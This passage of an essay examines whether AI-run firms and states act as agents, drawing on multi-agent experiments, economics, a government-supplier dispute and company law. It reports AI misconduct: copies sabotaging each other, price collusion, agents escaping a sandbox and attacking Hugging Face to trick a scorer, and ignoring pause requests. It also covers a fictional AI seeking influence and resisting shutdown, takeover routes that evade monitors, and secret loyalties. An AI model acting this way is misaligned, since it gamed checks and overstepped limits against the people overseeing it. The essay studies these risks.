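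The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no similar overall gap with two of OpenAI's models. One scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and the other often failed to send emails in the right format. Anthropic has since released several more models, so the size of the original gap is a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment does show that a developer cannot assume a team of agents will behave like a single agent it has tested.

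### Whether the team had a goal of its own

The same model made one choice alone and another in a group, which is some evidence that the organisation wanted profit although its members did not. However, the consultancy's view depended on whose emails the other members kept answering, not on combining votes as the board does in the discursive dilemma.

The intentional stance also gives some support to this conclusion, since by its standard the organisation was more single-minded than the agents inside it. Assuming that the organisation wants profit is nearly enough to predict its proposals, whereas predicting the single agent's proposals also requires knowing that it cares about ethics and how it weighs ethics against profit.

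But the profit goal came from the client's request, and every agent worked towards it. The organisation lost a constraint, which is different from gaining a goal. One could separate the two by giving the consultancy a commercial constraint that falls outside everyone's role, such as a rule that the bank must keep a certain reserve of cash. If the team dropped that rule as well, it would just be bad at remembering whatever is nobody's job. If it kept the cash rule and dropped only the ethical ones, it would look more like an agent with a preference for profit. The results of the twelve tasks don't show which is true, because the constraint at risk was always ethical.

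Tolland's human staff had some influence over its plans because they could refuse to take part, but refusing may give AI agents little influence. When some of the consultancy's agents refused to work on the proposal, the others finished it without them. A dispatcher who won't send the drone motors stops the job if she is the only dispatcher. If forty AI agents can do the same work, one agent's refusal stops the job only if the firm's rules allow it to.

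The members' character still mattered a great deal, since replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. An organisation's goals can therefore differ from its members' goals and still depend on them.

### Loyal agents, familiar failures

Patel's argument is strongest on conflicts of interest. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests that many other problems would remain. It argues that every group of agents with a goal has to solve certain universal problems of organising, whether its members are people or machines. As evidence, it sorts a catalogue of failures, drawn from 1,642 records of AI teams at work, "almost perfectly" under these problems. This test isn't very demanding, because most failures will fit somewhere if the headings are broad enough. Still, it would be surprising for the failures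 to fit so well if AI teams didn't share the problems of human organisations.

Passing on information is one such problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups built on the model Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. People make the same mistake in meetings, where they tend to discuss what everybody already knows. The agents had no conflict of interest, so removing agency costs would not have helped them.

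A team can also have all the facts and still record a false belief. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated service company run by five AI agents in roles such as finance, engineering and customer service. After an outage at a medical customer, each agent summarised the cause in terms of its own job and left something out. The next agent built on that summary, until the records no longer contained the cause. The billing system showed that the compensation clock had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a review and a credit. All five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected its account.

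A single agent that worked through the same events did not drift in this way. But the failure was hard to produce, and in several earlier versions of the simulation the agents kept the record accurate, for example when they could all read one shared document. So the experiment shows that this drift is possible but not how common it is. It also suggests that a company might be able to prevent it easily by keeping one full account that every agent can see.

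Dividing the work may even make a team more honest than its members. *Artificial organisations* (Waites, 2026) tests a system in which one agent writes a text, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent found fabricated material in 52% of the drafts, and the quality of the texts improved by 79% over an average of 4.3 rounds. When tasks were impossible without making things up, the system at first tried to fabricate material but then honestly refused. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of these results came from dividing the work and how much from trying again.

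In Waites's system, the checker's only job was verification, and the design fixed what each agent could see. In Shen's software team, the reviewers were coders who also had their own work, and they mostly ran the existing tests and approved. These differences may explain why review helped in Waites's system and failed in Shen's. If so, Tolland needs a better model less than it needs a checker that the other systems cannot leave out.

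Putting an agent in charge seems to achieve much less. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. In some teams it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, as with the AI chief executive of the shop in Project Vend. The older models made clashing changes and then abandoned them. Two newer models avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, both shared files and finished most of what it started. All the games were bad. For French, a chart with a chief executive at the top is part of what makes a corporation an agent, but the teams with such a chart still did not act as a single agent.

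### Why copies can get in each other's way

Copies of the same model often make the same choice without coordinating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game, 18 of them gave their own branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they all decided to request a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A human crowd might have done better, because some people would have stopped asking for a while.

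This weakens one of Patel's advantages. If ten human managers approve a loan, their agreement is some evidence that the loan is sound. Agreement among ten copies of one model is weaker evidence, because it is closer to one opinion repeated ten times. If the copies also tend to follow the majority, a few hostile or mistaken agents could pull the rest into a position hardly any would have taken alone. An organisation of copies could therefore be highly unified and, for the same reason, more likely to fail all at once.

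Copies of the same model can still come into conflict. Anthropic gave three copies the job of rewriting the same program, but told each to use a different programming language and didn't tell them about each other. The copies assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. With two older models, most runs either ended with one copy shutting the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Some of these agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them.

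The agents reached the truce by agreeing among themselves which of their instructions to drop. If Tolland's pricing and credit systems did this, the firm would stop working against itself, but it would also have a policy that no director had chosen.

### Whether smarter systems are more coherent

Most of these failures became rarer with newer models, but greater intelligence may not eliminate the rest. In a blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also worked on the experiments with the consultancy, proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent set of goals.

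Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by asking colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, AI models and human organisations. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence, and none of them knew the theory. Within each category, including organisations, the entries that the first group ranked as more intelligent were generally those that the second group ranked as less coherent. The survey measures opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complicated goals for confused ones. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment.

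He also speculates that corporations may be more coherent than individual people, because their rules for making decisions direct many people towards one goal. If that is right, a company made up of AI systems could be more coherent than the systems themselves, and developers might do better to work on how models cooperate than on making each model more powerful.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They divided a model's error into two parts:

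error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter when it faces the same question repeatedly. Incoherence, in this sense, is variance divided by total squared error. Suppose the right price for a delivery is £100. A pricing system that always quotes £110 has a bias of 10, no variance and a squared error of 100, so its incoherence is 0. A system that quotes £90 half the time and £110 the other half is right on average. Its squared error is also 100, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The first system behaves as if it had the goal of overcharging, while the second doesn't seem to have a consistent goal.

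In tests on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results are limited evidence about today's systems.

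*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. For example, a third pricing system that quotes £99 half the time and £101 the other half is almost perfect, with an error of only 1, yet its incoherence is also 1. A reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what the paper studied, which was whether a model makes the same errors each time.

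A commenter on the critique defines coherence in a way that is more useful for organisations, as how well a thing's parts work together for the same purpose. The commenter thinks that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that is coherently applied, so an organisation can become more effective while becoming less coherent. If Tolland has a capability of 100 and applies 80% of it coherently, its effectiveness is 80. If AI raises its capability to 400 and lowers the fraction to 50%, its effectiveness is 200. The new Tolland would be more powerful, but harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub concludes that we should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings and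 worry less about how coherent it is.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Suppose Tolland's pricing system has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 100, so that variance makes up 96% of its total error of 104. Averaging 25 answers would reduce the variance to 4 and the error to 8, half of which would be bias. A company of copies could therefore make its decisions more consistent by asking the same question many times, but the remaining error would increasingly be the model's own bias. The method also works only when a firm can repeat a decision before acting on it, as Tolland can when it prices a delivery but not when it signs a contract.

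### Where one firm stops and the next begins

All of this assumes a single firm with a clear boundary. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market costs money, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the result. A firm does a job itself when organising it internally costs less than using the market.

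Suppose a garage charges Tolland £200 for a lorry repair, and finding and dealing with the garage costs another £40. Tolland's own workshop could do the repair for £210, plus £20 for management. A specialist charges £100 for a tyre change, and finding and dealing with the specialist costs another £10. Tolland's workshop could do the tyre change for £105, plus £20 for management. AI could cut the cost of finding and dealing with outside firms by 90%, or the cost of management, or both.

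| | Repair: buy | Repair: do it inside | Tyres: buy | Tyres: do it inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | £240 | £230 | £110 | £125 |
| Cheap contracting | £204 | £230 | £101 | £125 |
| Cheap management | £240 | £212 | £110 | £107 |
| Both | £204 | £212 | £101 | £107 |

Tolland now repairs its own lorries and pays other firms to change their tyres. If only contracting becomes cheap, it closes its workshop and pays other firms for both jobs. If only management becomes cheap, it does both jobs itself and grows. If contracting and management both become cheap, their costs almost cancel out and the work goes to whoever does it best, in this case the specialists. The specialists could lose that advantage too if Tolland could copy their skills. Patel therefore expects firms to guard their data and trained models closely, since they could no longer rely on having better staff.

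Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that the cost of using markets is often the cost of human labour, and that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate and monitor contracts for very little. An agent can also bargain with hundreds of suppliers at once without getting impatient. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they do not claim that firms in general will shrink.

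Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether society will gain overall, because the savings could disappear. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose. A garage that receives 10,000 requests for a quote every morning would have the same problem, and might start to charge for replies. Something similar has already happened on the web, where the network company Cloudflare lets site owners charge AI agents for access. Firms may also deliberately make their prices hard to compare.

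In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on their work, the economist David Rothschild doubts that the savings will come automatically. AI agents could in theory make communication between businesses almost free, but large platforms profit when leaving is difficult, and they can stop agents from communicating with anyone outside. If most garages took bookings through one platform that shut out Tolland's agent, the £4 would rise back towards £40, and Tolland would keep its workshop. The boundary of the firm would then depend as much on the platform's business model as on the technology.

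Patel expects cheap management to make firms much larger, though not to produce one firm that absorbs the whole economy. A company's internal plans need some outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. If Tolland did everything itself and had no competitors, it could not find out that its repairs cost twice what they should. British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* leaves open whether firms without workers would become a few giants, millions of one-person companies, or networks of automated systems that trade with each other.

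These outcomes have different implications for Kulveit's claim that corporations could remain agents. If contracting became cheap enough, Tolland might sell its dispatch, pricing and credit systems to separate owners, who would then trade with each other for every delivery. A market has no goals, so Tolland would no longer be an agent, even though its systems still worked and its lorries still ran on time. If management became cheap instead, a giant company might buy Tolland and run it as a department, in which case the agent would be the giant company.

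It may also become harder to say how many agents there are. Anthropic placed between three and eight AI sellers in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list. The law would count them as separate competitors, but a customer would have found it hard to tell them from a single seller. They probably weren't one agent by List's conditions, because they shared only a price. If they had also pooled what they learned and planned together, as the copies in Patel's company do, there would be a good case for counting them as one agent, even if they were registered as separate companies.

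## Who controls an organisation that runs on AI

An organisation can act as a single coherent agent and still serve somebody else's goals, as Tolland Freight does if its planning system favours warehouses belonging to the system's supplier. Someone controls Tolland to the extent that a change in what they want would change what Tolland pursues, even against its own goals and commitments. Dependence alone doesn't amount to control. Tolland depends on the company that sells it diesel, but it would keep pursuing the same aims if that company's owners wanted something different and left the price unchanged.

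In a firm run by people, many people, including shareholders, directors, large customers and staff, have a little control in this sense. When AI does the thinking, most of that control could pass to the AI systems, the company that supplies them, or the few people who still give orders.

### A corporation inside a corporation

Scott Alexander, who imagined the battery company with no people left in it, later helped write a more detailed story about a company that loses control to its own AI. *AI 2027*, which he published with Kokotajlo and several colleagues in April 2025, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to do AI research. By June 2027 it is running 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, organised into subdivisions with their own managers. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams.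 The best researchers still have ideas, but the AIs often reply that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

Agent-3 also begins to advise on strategy, such as how to divide up resources and how to handle the government. The company's leaders are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. Tolland's purchasing manager likewise stopped questioning the AI's first choice. A good record on short-term decisions is weak evidence about long-term ones. In the story, Agent-3's tendency to tell people what they want to hear makes it least helpful where results are hardest to judge.

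By September, 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, are working at about fifty times human speed. A year passes inside the AI corporation every week, so an employee who checks its work each Monday is like a board that meets once a year. The staff have started to say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning the whole collective rather than any one copy.

The collective's goals differ from OpenBrain's. Training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 therefore wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it treats other demands as a nuisance, much as a chief executive might treat regulations. OpenBrain is no longer an independent agent, although it still has its name, board and contracts, and looks more successful than ever from outside.

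*AI 2027* is a story, and Kokotajlo and Alexander present its later part as much more speculative than its beginning. They thought events could move up to five times slower or faster, and a note added in July 2025 pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half. The loss of control also requires that the AIs' goals differ from the company's, that the copies cooperate, and that people are too slow to notice. Cooperation looked the least likely of these, since copies of one model often get in each other's way, but an incident in the summer of 2026 made it look more likely.

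### Agents with an aim that nobody gave them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

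METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had been trying to do (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had discovered within hours how to cheat on every task in the test, but worried that the automated scorer would disqualify them for it. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

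For about a week, this group came close to meeting List's conditions for agency. The group acted on a shared aim and a shared belief, which was false. The agents divided up the work and asked each other for help. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra's personal account of the investigation, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for what they called the "collective". Someone who knew only the instructions that OpenAI gave each agent would not have predicted this, but would have done much better by thinking of the group as trying to fool the scorer.

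The group was far from perfectly coherent. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked the work of others. Individual agents' scruples also had little effect. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which left them open to manipulation.

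OpenAI kept control of itself as a company. The agents weren't running any of its business, and once its security staff understood what was happening, they began to stop the tests and later isolated the model most involved. The agents' aim was also a distorted version of OpenAI's instruction to pass a test. A commenter on Cotra's post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task. That doubt may well be justified, but it is not very reassuring for a firm that runs on targets. If Tolland tells its systems to keep costs below a certain figure and an automated auditor checks the costs, the systems could come to treat the auditor as the obstacle.

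Poor communication within the company made matters worse. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access they should not have had. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents passed useful discoveries to one another within hours, so their unplanned organisation shared information better than the official one.

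Cotra thinks a later group of agents could go much further. It might keep itself running in secret inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control both the company and the AI it develops. She expected agents to be capable of the first of these steps within about six months. She also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known half a year earlier to a full takeover by AI.

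"Halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. The investigation covered one week of activity and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Still, a company that relied on AI to watch its AI would be vulnerable to the process Cotra describes. Anthropic already leaves nearly all of this watching to automated monitors. If the monitors sided with the agents, people would have few other ways to find out what the agents were doing.

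### Whether organisations matter if the first powerful AI goes wrong

The commenter who attacked the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement in 2022 could cite the incident as support, because the trouble began between a developer and its models. The commenter argued that nobody had a plan for solving that problem, so people turned to politics and governance, which looked less hopeless.

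Kulveit replied that the two of them disagreed about whether change would be continuous. If it is, even the most powerful AI system will be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, and the world will have become strange long before anything decisive happens. He asked whether corporations and states would by then have moved important parts of their thinking to AI, whether governments would regulate this, and whether AI would do some of the regulating. He also asked whether AI systems inside companies such as OpenAI would do much of the AI safety work.

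The last question now looks like his best point, since Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research. The developers who have to solve the commenter's problem are organisations that think partly with AI, so "the developers" and "the AI" are both parts of the same company. How warnings travel inside that company, and how much pressure it faces from rivals, can affect whether it finds a faulty model in time.

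However, problems can interact without being equally difficult. A company with excellent communications and no rivals might still not know how to give an AI the goals the company wants. Another participant objected that Kulveit was using "continuity" to cover separate assumptions, including that takeoff would be slow and that some AI systems would be too weak to threaten humanity but strong enough to help make their successors safe. Someone could accept the first assumption and doubt the second. A third participant didn't think continuity was the real disagreement.

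The hostile commenter may therefore be right about which problem is hardest. But that doesn't make the fate of organisations a side issue, because organisations are trying to solve that problem.

### When many organisations think with one model

Even if the AI systems have no troublesome aims of their own, Tolland can still lose its independence to their supplier, which might tune them to favour the supplier's interests. The supplier could also shape Tolland without meaning to. If hundreds of organisations rely on the same model, they take on its tendencies and may all make the same mistake.

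Even a more accurate model can do harm in this way. Suppose 1,000 financially sound small hauliers apply to three lenders. Each lender uses its own method and wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, only one haulier will be rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the lenders all switch to the same better model, which wrongly rejects only 5%. Each lender makes half as many mistakes, but all three reject the same 50 hauliers, who cannot get a loan from any of them.

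Organisations that share a model may act at the same time. If the model predicts a strike at one port, every haulage firm that uses it might send its lorries to the next port on the same morning and block the roads there. Each firm's decision would have been sensible if the others had not made it too.

The effect in practice is probably weaker than in the example with the lenders. Human lenders already share some mistakes because they read the same credit reports, and firms that use the same model give it different data and instructions. But Anthropic's agents tended to make similar choices even without talking to each other. The Hugging Face incident is a more serious case. Most of the activity came from one model, and many agents acted on the same mistaken idea about the scorer. Those agents were also talking to each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the mistake came from the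 shared model and how much from the messages. None of the agents in either case worked for separate firms, so this evidence shows how correlated errors could arise, but not how large they would be across an industry.

Several organisations do not become one agent by making the same mistakes, because they have no common plan and each may still be pursuing its own goals. But their shared AI supplier could change what all of them do by releasing a new version. It could also correct a mistake in all of them at once, which no one could do for three lenders that each used a different method.

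### The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier

In 2026 a state and its AI supplier disagreed over who should decide how the state used AI. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the company would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

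On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider. He wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

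Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. The law in her case concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that it did not cover a supplier that enforced its contract terms in good faith. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also remarked that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

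On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" the design or operation of a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but based their decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep its contractors from using it in defence work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering a further review.

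The majority was right that when a department thinks with a model, the limits the supplier trained into it also limit what the department can do, and that the supplier might add more. Anthropic still did not control the department, since it could refuse two uses but could not make the department do anything. In June, only four months after the break, a senior official said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

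A ministry that had relied on one model for ten years, and had dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it, would find it much harder to leave. Anthropic's limits were also public, so the department could object to them, whereas Tolland cannot object to a preference for certain warehouses if it doesn't know about it. The government put pressure on its supplier too. Hegseth ordered defence contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, which threatened a good deal of the company's other business. A state that can do that may end up controlling its supplier instead.

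People can accept all these facts and still disagree about the dispute. Some think a private company was overruling the lawful choices of an elected government, while others think it was refusing an order that a decent official would also have refused.

### Leaders without anyone to refuse them

Tolland's directors could plan only what the depot staff would accept. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society that runs on machines, calls such limits on leaders "implicit guardrails". An institution stops working if enough people walk out, and employees who do carry out an unethical order may still tell the public about it. *Liberty by Design* also claims that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which makes it harder for a commander to seize power.

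In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this to governments. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, and describe three ways such systems could help a small group take over a state. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or the army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most advanced AI, which would give them abilities that nobody else has. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt a takeover, and that it could happen in established democracies.

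Replacing people with copies of one AI model can weaken the check even if the model isn't loyal and has as much conscience as the people did. Suppose an illegal plan needs forty officials, each with a 90% chance of going along with it, and a single refusal would expose it. If they decide independently, the plan has only a 1.5% chance of succeeding (0.9^40). If copies of a model with the same 90% chance of going along fill all forty posts and all decide alike, the plan has a 90% chance. Even a model that refused half the time would give it a 50% chance.

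Real officials don't decide independently. They watch each other and are afraid, and a leader planning something illegal will choose people he trusts. One refusal also often changes nothing. The real gap is therefore smaller than in these figures. But with AI, a leader can reword the request until a copy agrees, and a refusal doesn't leave behind an angry official who might talk to a journalist.

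Conversely, a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse in all forty posts, and searching would not turn up a more obliging copy. This could be a stronger safeguard than human conscience, but that depends on who trains the model and who can replace it. A ruler who can have it retrained, or can switch to a supplier whose model will comply, faces only a short delay. The Pentagon's dispute was not a test of this safeguard, because it concerned uses that the department regarded as lawful, but it does show that a government may replace a supplier whose model it finds too restrictive.

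To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their most advanced models. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make a state less dependent on any one of them. *Liberty by Design* proposes giving courts and legislatures their own AI so that their oversight can keep pace with an automated executive. Both approaches would replace an unplanned check with safeguards that people must build and maintain, possibly against the wishes of those they restrain.

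A leader who gets rid of everyone who could refuse him may also lose the means to control his AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power, because he has to trust the AI to seize power for him and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. But the same reader noted that if the AI took over a country and then handed power back to the person who gave the order, that would be some evidence that it was obeying him.

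### Whether such a state is still a group agent

Imagine a president who has replaced his 50,000 officials with AI systems that obey his latest instruction. Last year he signed a treaty, and today he wants to break it. In an ordinary state, diplomats would object, generals might delay and a court might rule against him, so the state could go on treating the treaty as binding after he stopped. The AI systems would break the treaty when he told them to, so this state would keep it only as long as he wanted to.

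The state still has accurate beliefs, clear goals and the means to act, so it seems to satisfy List's three conditions. But all its goals are the president's. We gain little by treating the state as an agent in its own right, as with the film society whose president could tell us nearly everything it was going to do. "The state wants to leave the treaty" is only shorthand for what the president wants.

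If the systems also had to follow a constitution that the president could not change alone, they could refuse to break the treaty, and the state would again have a view that was not his. Whether the state would be a *group* agent depends on whether AI systems can count as members of a group. If they cannot, it would be an agent with one human member, and it could sometimes act against his wishes.

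The president's death would test whether the AI systems were only his instruments. If they were, they would have no aims once he was gone and would wait for somebody new to command them. If they continued to carry out his last instructions instead, the state would be pursuing goals that no living person had chosen. It would also still function and collect taxes, unlike the state without a sovereign that Hobbes compared to a carcass.

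Most cases would be less clear. The president can review only a tiny part of what his AI systems do, and he learns about the world from summaries they write. If the systems select what he hears about the treaty, they have some influence over whether he wants to break it. A company or a state may therefore have several controllers at once. Its leader gives the orders, its AI systems shape what the leader believes, and the supplier can change those systems.

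### AI as a fourth kind of actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and should no longer be treated only as something those actors use. It does not claim that AI is conscious or that it should be a legal person. It argues that people came to treat corporations and states as actors for practical reasons, not because they had found a soul in them.

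Under one proposed test, something is an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. By this test, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it is responding to another actor's decision. A market fails the test because it has no clear boundary and makes no decisions that anyone can trace to it.

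This test is too easy to pass on its own. A traffic light passes it, because drivers arrange their behaviour around the light, respond to its signals and cannot override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues rule out such cases by adding that the systems combine information from huge numbers of sources, have values built into them, work in ways that even their designers do not fully understand, and become so embedded in an institution that removing them is very disruptive. A fraud-detection system might have all of these qualities and still have no goals in List's sense, so their "actor" is a much broader category than an agent.

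They want to extend the separation of powers to all four kinds of actor, so that each can check the others. They developed the idea for liberal democracies with market economies, and leave open how it would apply elsewhere. Extending it this way would help to reveal unintended power. If one model rejects the same 50 hauliers at every lender, no single lender has shut them out of the market, and the model's supplier may not know that they have been shut out. Someone who looks only at people, firms and states could miss the cause.

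The proposal fits less well when AI does an organisation's own thinking. If AI systems make all of Tolland's decisions, counting them as a separate actor from Tolland is a little like counting the directors' brains as separate actors from the directors. It makes sense only if the systems pursue a goal that Tolland doesn't, as Agent-4 does inside OpenBrain. And when a few people give the orders, calling the AI an actor could help them avoid responsibility. For example, a president whose systems emptied the opposition's bank accounts could claim that the systems made the decision.

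## The legal standing of organisations without human decision-makers

When a decision made by AI systems harms someone, the party to sue is usually the company or state that used the systems, because it is a legal person. A court does not first ask whether the company or state is also an agent.

A dormant shell company has a name, a registration number and perhaps £100 in the bank, but no staff, plans or business. It can own a house and be sued, but it has no beliefs or goals, so it does not meet List's conditions for agency. By contrast, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to forming a group agent, but the group had no registration or property. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI, but not the group.

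A company does not need to be able to think to be a legal person, so it remains one even when no humans make its decisions. Dan-Cohen relied on this when he imagined his Personless Corporation. It is less clear that a real company could remove its last human owner and manager.

### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do it in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American kind of company whose owners are called members. They don't have to pay its debts, and they can run it almost however they like under a contract called an operating agreement. Suppose a founder has written a program that can run a haulage business, and wants it to carry on without her:

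1. She registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides. If the program approves a contract, for example, the company is bound by it.
3. She gives the company some money and the rights to the program.
4. She withdraws as a member. The company now has no members, but the agreement still ties it to the program's decisions.

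A program that makes a company's decisions can buy, sell and sue through the company. This gives the program most of the practical benefits of legal personhood, although it is not a legal person and the company remains the owner of any property, such as lorries.

Whether this would work depends mostly on the last step. Under a model statute that many US states have drawn on, an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern thinks the founder could override that rule in advance in the operating agreement, because the statute does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), arguing that LLC statutes assume an LLC has members and that courts should not read them as indirectly allowing legal personhood for AI. Delaware, where many American companies register, also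 dissolves an LLC without members unless somebody acts to continue it.

The founder could try to get round this by setting up two LLCs and making each the only member of the other. Both would then have a member, though no human would own either. A judge might accept this or treat it as an obvious trick.

An empty company would also have no members to defend its operating agreement if, for example, a hacker replaced its program with one that paid him all the profits. It would face everyday obstacles too. The US tax authority asks for the name of a human being when a company applies for a tax number, and a bank will ask who controls the account.

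British law blocks the route more directly by requiring every company to have at least one human director. Tolland Freight could not have given both directors' seats to AI systems in quarter 20. It could have kept one director, paid him £500 a month, and let him sign whatever the planning system drafted. He would have legal duties and could face serious legal consequences for neglecting them, but he would do none of Tolland's thinking. A founder who wants software to run her company therefore gains little from Bayern's last step, and can avoid most of the legal doubt by keeping one person in place.

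### Competition for registrations

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's route works and argued that governments would find such companies very hard to prevent. He thought algorithms could already control most kinds of company in most countries, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. In March 2025, the US Treasury dropped a rule that had required most small American companies to report who owned or controlled them.

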